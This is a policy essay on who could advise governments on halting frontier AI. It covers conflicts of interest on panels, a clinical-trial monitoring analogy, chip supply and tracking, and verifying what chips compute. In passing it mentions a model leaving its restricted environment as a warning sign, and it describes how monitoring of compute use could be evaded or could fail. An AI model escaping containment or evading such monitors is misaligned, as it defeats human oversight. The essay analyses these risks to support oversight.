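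The Act doesn't cover groups made up wholly of federal officials. Critics of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney said that industry lobbyists had taken part in its work, but in 2005 an appeals court held that outsiders bring a group under the Act only if they have a vote on its decisions or a veto over them. The White House can therefore hear developers in private, as long as only officials decide. Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks take part in Trump's Super Intelligence Force from outside the cabinet, so whether the Act covers it may depend on whether they have a vote and whether they hold temporary government posts.

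Congress chartered the National Academies, which are private bodies, to advise the government on science. A 1997 amendment to the Act bars them from appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest to a committee unless they promptly and publicly disclose the conflict and decide that it is unavoidable. Their 2003 conflict-of-interest policy, since revised, defined a conflict as an interest that "could significantly impair the individual's objectivity", without requiring proof that the person was biased.

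The 2003 policy treated strong opinions separately, as bias, which a committee could balance with opposing opinions. It excluded people for bias only if they were so committed to one view that they wouldn't consider evidence against it, or if others could reasonably suspect this of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a developer's chief lobbyist might both fail that test for a committee on halting AI, although either could testify to it. The exception for unavoidable conflicts is riskier. A developer could argue that the committee must include one of its engineers because only they understand its training runs. The committee could instead question the engineer as a witness.

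The EU's AI Act excludes more people by requiring the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. The panel advises the officials who enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and its experts must publish a declaration of their interests. A regulation by the European Commission (2025) repeats the independence requirement. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a systemic risk without waiting for officials to ask.

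The EU's wording has odd results. It would exclude Nvidia's engineers because Nvidia releases AI models of its own, but TSMC, an Anthropic shareholder, might not count as a provider. The rule also covers only ties to companies. The Commission selects the experts, and under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on a proposal by its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. Officials can therefore veto how the panel works, but not what it concludes.

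Recusal is common on bodies that make many separate decisions. A scientist with a Google grant can leave the room when a committee discusses Google's model and return for OpenAI's. Recusal is little use when the committee is considering a halt, because a halt would affect every developer and the scientist would have to miss the whole discussion. Disclosure alone is also weak, since people correct poorly for a conflict of interest even when they know about it. The remaining options for advice on a halt are to exclude anyone with a large financial stake and to balance members who hold strong opinions.

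### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation. It gives governments evidence by assessing research on AI, but does not recommend policies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article appeared on 25 September, four days after the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, but the UN doesn't appear to have published a statement, so this claim relies on the newspaper's account.

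Some ties of this kind were already public. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also helps lead LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. LawZero began in 2025 with donations from several sources, including Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn has also supported calls to pause AI, so it isn't obvious how his donation would bias an assessment.

A job ties an adviser to a company more directly than a donation does. Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members hold their main post at a large US technology company, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft. The EU's rule would exclude both.

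On the day the panel published its brief, a reporter asked Barral about public warnings from former employees of AI companies, including one who said that developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, also called for calm discussion at the event, so the remark doesn't show that Barral's employer influenced her. But she was speaking as a member of an independent panel while being an executive at one of the companies the warnings concerned.

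The UN panel's rules offer little protection against conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts at nomination and to keep disclosing them after appointment. It bars UN employees and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. It doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal. According to Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own procedures.

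Critics had pointed out these gaps before the Byline Times report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in July that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The panel had also published no declarations of members' interests. They compared it with the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the UN's climate panel, where a standing committee reviews declarations in confidence. They recommended published declarations and a committee with the power to make members step aside. Dignum is unlikely to have been hostile to the panel, since she had belonged to the UN advisory group that proposed it.

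The UN panel's independence from governments is also in dispute. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. However, the panel's findings don't need UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, whereas governments approve the summary of each climate panel report line by line.

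The UN has also convened a commission that is clearly not independent. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among the commission's members. Governments can at least discount its recommendations, because its members' interests are obvious.

### The US testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced AI models for the US Commerce Department. Its staff don't work for developers, so the concern is political control. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired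 him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

The report on the White House relies on two anonymous former officials, but an earlier report supports it. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

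Some people see advantages in the arrangement, because testers closer to the president might get more attention and money. CAISI could use both. Even excellent testing is of little use if no decision-maker reads the results, and CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic has committed 7,000 times CAISI's annual budget to compute for the next 12 months.

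Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No evidence has emerged that it has, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy. Some test results, such as instructions for making a weapon, do need to stay secret. Congress could still require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, which would let the White House see the results first but not suppress them.

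### Who decides to stop a clinical trial

Medicine has a well-established system for independent advice on when to stop a trial. A large drug trial may run for years, and in that time the drug may turn out to be killing patients, or saving so many that it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group. The company sponsoring the trial has too much at stake to judge this alone, so it sets up a data monitoring committee to review the results as they come in.

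A clinical trial's data monitoring committee usually has three to about ten members, including doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. Under the FDA's guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), members shouldn't have a significant financial interest in the outcome or treat patients in the trial. The sponsor generally appoints them and pays them for their time.

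In the open part of a meeting, the sponsor can discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data. Everyone from the sponsor leaves before the closed part, in which a statistician from outside the company shows the committee how patients on the drug are doing compared with those in the comparison group. A sponsor that saw these figures could change the trial to favour its drug, or its executives could trade on them. Doctors who heard that the drug was ahead might refuse to put patients in the comparison group, and the trial would fail before it produced an answer.

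The committee and sponsor agree before the trial on how strong the evidence must be to stop early. They need this rule because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% standard will wrongly find one in 5% of trials. If the committee applies the same standard at five evenly spaced reviews and stops at the first positive result, it will be wrong in about 14% of trials.

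Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979), which demands very strong evidence early and relaxes as data accumulate. For five reviews, the following limits keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%:

| Review | Share of planned data | Stop if a useless drug would produce so large a difference less often than |
|---|---|---|
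| 1 | 20% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 1 in 24 |

Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug seems to be doing harm. They also treat the limits as guides, since an unexpected side effect may require action that the rules don't cover.

The monitoring committee only advises the sponsor, which decides whether to stop the trial. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million, in some 15,000 patients. On 30 November its chief executive praised the drug to investors as one of the most important of its generation. Two days later the committee recommended stopping the trial, because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial at once and lost about $21 billion in market value on the next trading day. Because the committee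 had reviewed the results in closed sessions, the chief executive had not known how deaths in the two groups compared when he praised the drug.

A monitoring committee isn't fully independent by the five tests. The sponsor chooses the members, pays them and might hire them again. The system still works because the members are guaranteed access to the results, they agree on the stopping rule before anyone knows whom it will hurt, and people other than the sponsor can act on their warnings. The FDA can order a trial to stop, and a company that ignored a warning about deaths would face ruinous lawsuits.

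### Could a similar committee watch over AI?

A government could use the same design for frontier models. Before a training run began, it would approve a list of tests and the results that would trigger a review, and a committee from outside the company would receive every result. The rule would have to limit retests so that a developer couldn't repeat a test until its model passed. If a dangerous model passes a test 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Running many different tests would raise the risk of false alarms. If the committee ran 20 separate tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a safe model would have a 64% chance of failing at least one.

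The rule would also need a precise measure. Monitoring committees rarely disagree about how many deaths have occurred, but METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the same models might have crossed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds.

The analogy with medicine also fails in more serious ways. A drug trial has a comparison group, so the committee can count how many extra people the drug has killed, but there is no such group for frontier AI. A committee advising on AI would have to rely on warning signs, such as a model leaving its restricted environment, because it would be too late to recommend a halt after a catastrophe. Experts disagree about how well these signs predict disaster.

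Withholding results from the developer would also be impractical. Pfizer could run its trial without knowing which group was doing better, but engineers have to watch a model during training and see its failures to fix them. The developer will therefore usually know the results first, so the committee would need direct access to the records.

Stopping a drug trial mostly affects one drug, so the sponsor can reasonably make the final decision. A halt on frontier AI would affect every developer and much of the economy. The committee could report that a model had crossed a limit, but the government would decide whether to halt, and it should receive the report at the same time as the company. A pause would also need a rule for restarting, which a monitoring committee seldom has to write because few abandoned drugs return.

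### Advisers for Congress

Most US bodies that could advise on a halt, including CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force, answer to the president. If Congress wanted to order a halt against the president's wishes, it would need its own experts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues for a joint select committee on AI in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The paper is mainly concerned with the danger of AI that automates AI research.

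A joint select committee is a temporary committee with members from the House and the Senate. Congress can give it staff, the power to demand documents and a deadline. The format suits AI because no existing committee covers the whole subject, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted in its 2024 roadmap. But the committee chairs who are lobbying to keep their jurisdictions may oppose it. A joint committee also can't send bills to the House and Senate unless Congress gives it that power, so it might produce only another report. The final report of the House's 2024 bipartisan task force on AI recommended that Congress take an incremental approach and keep monitoring AI, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

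The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, shows how powerful a congressional oversight committee can be. Its nine senators and nine representatives could propose laws to both chambers. The government's Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about secret work, so the committee didn't depend on officials' goodwill. Over time it came to champion nuclear power, and critics accused it of promoting the industry it was supposed to oversee. An AI committee with a permanent interest in the technology's success could also end up promoting it.

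Members of Congress would also fail a test of financial independence more often than a good scientific panel, because they need donations to win elections. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million ahead of the 2026 elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the regulation debate.

The committee's staff could be more independent than its members. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose analysts worked under a board with equal numbers from each party. A joint committee could hire a smaller team on similar terms. It could bar these staff from holding shares in developers or chip companies, and from working for one until two years after they leave.

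## Chip experts: can the supply of computing power be stopped and counted?

Whether governments could stop the supply of AI chips and find those already sold depends on factories, sales records and smuggling routes. Most people who know these subjects well work for chip companies.

### Making an AI chip

Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for other firms). TSMC builds up the circuits in dozens of layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For the finest layers it needs lithography machines that print the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light, because ordinary light has too long a wavelength to draw such narrow lines. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory.

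A processor this fast would sit idle if it had to wait for ordinary memory. Memory companies therefore stack chips to make high-bandwidth memory. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts several of these stacks beside the processor on a base with very fine wiring. Other firms then build the finished chips into servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the few companies that can do the hardest steps:

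| Step | Companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML only | Netherlands |
| Advanced processors | TSMC makes almost all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival at a comparable scale | Taiwan |

This concentration makes a halt on supply conceivable. Making an AI chip requires every step, so governments could stop production by closing any one of them, but some closures would take effect faster than others. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using its existing ones until they needed parts or repairs. If TSMC stopped packaging chips, the supply of new ones would stop almost at once.

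According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and other products, but inspectors could tell them apart because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory. A government could therefore stop AI chip production without closing the whole factory. The main gap is China, whose emerging supply chain would keep running unless China joined the halt.

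Neither group is neutral. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with human extinction. Their account of who makes what is easy to check, but their judgements about what would be enough to enforce a halt need a second opinion from someone who has worked in a chip factory.

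### What a government would need to know

An official planning a halt would first need to know how many chips exist and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.4 million. Epoch has matched only 15% of all chips to a particular data centre, but it looked only for large data centres.

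Officials with access to company records could count chips more accurately, and they wouldn't have to rely on Nvidia for the total. An H100 contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose the three memory companies had sold 100 million stacks for AI chips, and the chip designers' records accounted for 95 million. The missing five million would be enough for a million H100s. Some would turn out to be scrap or spares, but the government would know how large a gap it had to explain.

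It would also need to know how long chips last. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip typically has a life of a few years. But owners often retire working chips because better ones come out, and they would repair the old ones if they couldn't buy new ones. Data-centre operators have the failure rates that would show how quickly the stock would shrink.

Production could stop quickly, though someone would have to decide what to do with half-finished wafers. How fast it could restart depends on what happens to the factories. If engineers kept the machines in working order, production might resume within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for frontier AI. Governments would therefore want to maintain the factories for a short pause and dismantle them for a permanent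 shutdown.

Smugglers can usually get chips without stealing them, by buying servers through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then reselling them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows. In one alleged smuggling case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology, according to an NBC story relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, that money would buy up to 80,000 chips, close to the low end of the estimate.

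Consumer hardware is harder to control because so many people own it. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has about a fifth of the H100's speed for this kind of work, so in theory about 75 of them could match 16 H100s. In practice they would do worse, because gaming cards have less memory and much slower connections to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, so a government would need an engineer to measure how much training a warehouse full of them could do.

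### Compute limits and registered chips

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that combines limits on training with control of chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would not.

These limits are very strict. The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed that lower limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

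To enforce the limits, governments would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to gather and register its chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and secretly repair them.

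The draft also sets a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s. Forty-one RTX 5090s in one place would exceed it, so the rule could cover a large collection of gaming cards.

The timetable is doubtful because the text gives countries 120 days to find every group of chips above the limit, while Scher and colleagues' own search plan allows two years to find groups of between 16 and 100 chips.

### How many hidden chips would matter?

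If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips would take 29 days.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the training run would take two years on 16 chips and 12 days on 1,000. They assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and that the calculations use less precise numbers, which doubles the chips' speed. Someone hiding a training run would have strong reason to use less precise numbers too.

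Better algorithms shorten these times further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The table shows how many chips could finish a run within a year at 40% of peak speed, and how many could produce an equally capable model later if that trend continued.

| Size of run today (FLOP) | Chips needed today | In two years | In four years |
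|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 9 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 90 | 10 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The smallest numbers are theoretical, because a few chips wouldn't have enough memory to train a large model efficiently. But the table still shows how much depends on where governments set the limit. If the danger begins at 10²⁶, officials need to find hidden groups of several thousand chips now, and groups of under a thousand in two years. If it begins at 10²⁴, a group of 80 chips already matters, and it could finish a banned run within the two years that Scher and colleagues allow for finding it.

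Experts disagree widely on the limit. The four proposals with a firm ban that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, which means looking for anything from 80 chips to 80,000. Chip experts can't settle the question, because the right limit depends on how dangerous a model of each size would be.

Algorithms don't improve steadily either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. They would therefore restrict research on better training methods too. If that worked, the numbers in the table would fall more slowly, but scientists would have to be policed as well as hardware.

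Hidden chips are most dangerous when they can be used together. A hundred thousand smuggled chips scattered among hundreds of companies are less of a threat than 8,000 in one building with fast connections. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections between sites, so scattered chips are more of a threat than they used to be.

### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size of cluster each method of control stops working. They are much more confident about new chips than about old ones:

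| Method | How well they expect it to work |
|---|---|
| Following each new chip from factory to registered data centre | Sufficient today, and still effective if the limit falls, although small thefts would matter more |
| Refusing to send chips outside the agreement | Much the same |
| Controlling factories and their equipment | Works today because a secret factory couldn't make frontier chips, but weakens if simpler chips become dangerous |
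| Tracing owners through sales records | Finds most owners but not always the building |
| Satellite images | Reliable for about 10,000 H100s or more, doubtful at 1,000 and useless at 100 |
| Electricity records | Show a site of 10,000 H100s as a large user, but not whether it is a data centre or a factory |

Satellites miss small data centres because their cooling equipment doesn't stand out. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A thousand can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre container. The evidence for the 10,000-chip detection limit is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten admit. It comes from one piece of software that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

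The chip experts' confidence about new chips concerns only whether tracking is technically possible. They leave out laws, costs and governments that refuse to cooperate. Tracking every new chip would also do nothing about the chips already hidden.

Location tracking could help keep chips where their owners say they are. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require exporters to verify location through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chip itself. A signal's timing limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In an optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Singapore can answer a nearby server within a few milliseconds, but from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so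 a chip can't appear closer to the server than it is.

A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, or extract the secret code that identifies it and use that code to answer from another machine. If a disconnected chip stopped answering, officials would at least know to look for it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that under the bill officials could locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose a stricter measure next year that would require an advanced chip to confirm it had a valid licence before connecting. That would be much more useful in a halt, because a government could stop renewing the licences.

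Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the bill in the annual defence package, along with two other bills on chip exports. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one.

### Should governments stop making chips altogether?

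In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called for the world to stop building AI chips, and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them. He thought this would be more robust than a complicated system for verifying how people use chips.

He has a point. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are very hard to hide, and only a few can make frontier chips. Inspectors checking that a production line is idle don't need to understand software or read secret training code. Mistakes would also do less damage, because every month without production would leave fewer chips to lose track of later.

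The main weakness of a halt on chip production is the chips that companies already own. If all 20.2 million were as fast as the H100s in the example and could work as one machine, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four hours. Waiting for them to wear out wouldn't help much. If a tenth failed each year and nobody made replacements, about two thirds would still work after four years. If algorithms also kept improving at the same rate, those remaining chips could do 53 times as much useful training as the whole stock can today. A halt on production would therefore also need limits on training or research, at least for the first several years.

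The other objection is cost. Scher and colleagues note that a ban would forgo everything the new chips could have done for harmless uses of AI. Companies also need chips to run existing models, so as demand grew, prices would rise for hospitals as well as developers. Krueger's proposal to stop maintaining the factories would add to the cost if the halt turned out to be short, and might also reduce the supply of phone processors made in the same plants.

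Scher and colleagues would let production continue where inspectors can track the chips and stop it where they can't. Governments could also cap the number of chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand approved uses a little. This would preserve more of the benefits but depends on the tracking system working. Krueger's plan makes more sense for a government that thinks it has only a few years to act and can't build such a system in time. Krueger holds that view, but it is a judgement about AI rather than chips.

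### What Nvidia knows and what it would lose

Nvidia could answer many of a government's questions better than anyone else. It knows how many chips it has sold, who bought them, and how they can be identified. But it would also lose more from a halt than almost any other company. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate of data-centre sales, a two-year stop to the production of AI chips would cost it about $860 billion in revenue.

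A halt would hurt Nvidia's suppliers too. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future purchases, and attributed the latest increase mainly to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A memory engineer at Micron or SK Hynix is therefore no more neutral about a halt than an engineer at Nvidia. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, so it has a stake in another of the chip bills, the Match Act, which would make US allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

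The debate on chip tracking shows how such interests can affect technical advice. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who wants the bill to pass, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

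Nvidia's products partly support his position. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country they are in. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia now requires customers to use software that tracks chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). It is therefore hard to claim that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate, though the association's word "untested" may be fair for tracking chips held by a skilled smuggler.

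People who say tracking works can also have a stake. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to Congress in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit.

The Senate hearing also tested Nvidia's assurances about smuggling. In November 2025, Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel had barred sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, five months earlier. Huang said the counsel did so after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

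Huang told the senators that his statements had been truthful and that he had learned of the ban only later. He accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. Even on Huang's account, "no diversion" meant only that Nvidia had not found any, and inspectors who can't see a shipment will rarely detect that it was diverted. A government that hears such a statement should ask how many chips the company tried to check and how many it saw.

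Huang also said that no company can stop smuggling alone, and described chips reaching China through "our customers' customers' customer". This is a useful warning about any system that relies on the seller. Officials can take it seriously and still agree with Senator John Kennedy, who said in December 2025 that he didn't consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race*, 2025).

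### Other people who understand chips

Export-control officials are the obvious alternative. They can demand sales records, they see companies' licence applications, and their job is to find people who break the rules. But they answer to politicians who may want the sales to go ahead. Infobae cites a New York Times report that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. This doesn't prove that the contact caused the transfer. Senator Elizabeth Warren went further in her opening statement, saying that the department had "reportedly muzzled investigators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That remains an allegation. A government could protect career investigators by letting them report directly to Congress as well as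 to the commerce secretary.

Academic engineers can better judge whether a tracking system is secure, because they can attack it and publish what they find. They seldom know how many chips left a factory last month, and some depend on chip companies for research money or equipment. A university laboratory that gets free chips from Nvidia should not be the only one to test Nvidia's software.

Research institutes have done much of the public work on counting chips. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company reports, permits and satellite images, so other people can check them. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop a mathematics benchmark, which is a reason to ask about Epoch's funding but hardly a reason to doubt its count of data centres. According to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September that signals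 from the chip would be the cheapest way to verify location and the hardest to evade. That contradicts the industry association, and a government could ask both to show their calculations.

Retired engineers from TSMC, ASML or the memory companies may be the best people to ask how quickly a factory could stop and restart, because they have done it after earthquakes, power cuts and falls in demand. They would need to sell their shares, and their old employers would have to release them from confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge goes out of date within a few years, so a government should keep recruiting people who have just left. It could also pay some of them to test chip tracking by giving them a hundred tracked chips and six months to try to smuggle them undetected.

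## Compute-monitoring experts: can anyone see what the chips are doing?

If a halt stops training but leaves existing models in service, inspectors who have found a data centre must still determine whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving a permitted one. They could find out by reading the code, but no company wants a foreign government to see it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state might come to guard its AI code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The operator therefore has to show what its chips did without revealing its secrets.

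### How training differs from serving

Training a model and serving it to users involve the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors have to tell them apart by the pattern of the work. In each training step, the chips run a batch of data through the model, calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors, and adjust the weights. Serving only involves running data through the model.

The difference is clearest in network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different data and must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, they exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. Serving the same model takes a few dozen to a few hundred closely linked chips, which only have to send answers to users. If such a group produced 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second and each took 200 bytes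 to send, it would need 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, each exchange in the training run would take nearly three hours, and 10,000 steps would take more than three years.

Training also needs more memory than serving, because the chips must store corrections and other working data for every weight. During serving, the processors stay busy while reading a user's prompt but spend much of their time waiting for data from memory while writing the answer.

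Training and serving also differ in their power use. In a large training run, the chips compute and then exchange data in step with one another, about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving doesn't produce this rhythm, because requests arrive at random and vary in length.

Training and serving could become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model spends much of its training producing answers that the developer's software grades.

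A permitted model can also do forbidden work. Claude already does part of Anthropic's AI research, and the chips running it would look to an inspector as if they were serving an ordinary model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests that intercepted traffic could prove that nobody was using an approved model to develop unsafe AI. But automated checks would have to read what users asked the model to do, which is far more intrusive than metering electricity.

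### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on what AI chips do. The working paper, written for the American think tank RAND, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and assumes that some states will try to cheat.

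| Layer | What it measures | Who collects the evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and data each chip ran | The chips sign records, which inspectors check | Anything reliable, if someone has broken the chip's security |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have examined | Work that doesn't cross a tapped cable, or encrypted data without the key |
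| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors that the operator can't alter | The exact work, or small amounts of undeclared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Employees who come forward | A violation by a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Inspectors | A violation by people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked systems | Each state's own agencies | Proof that other countries can check |

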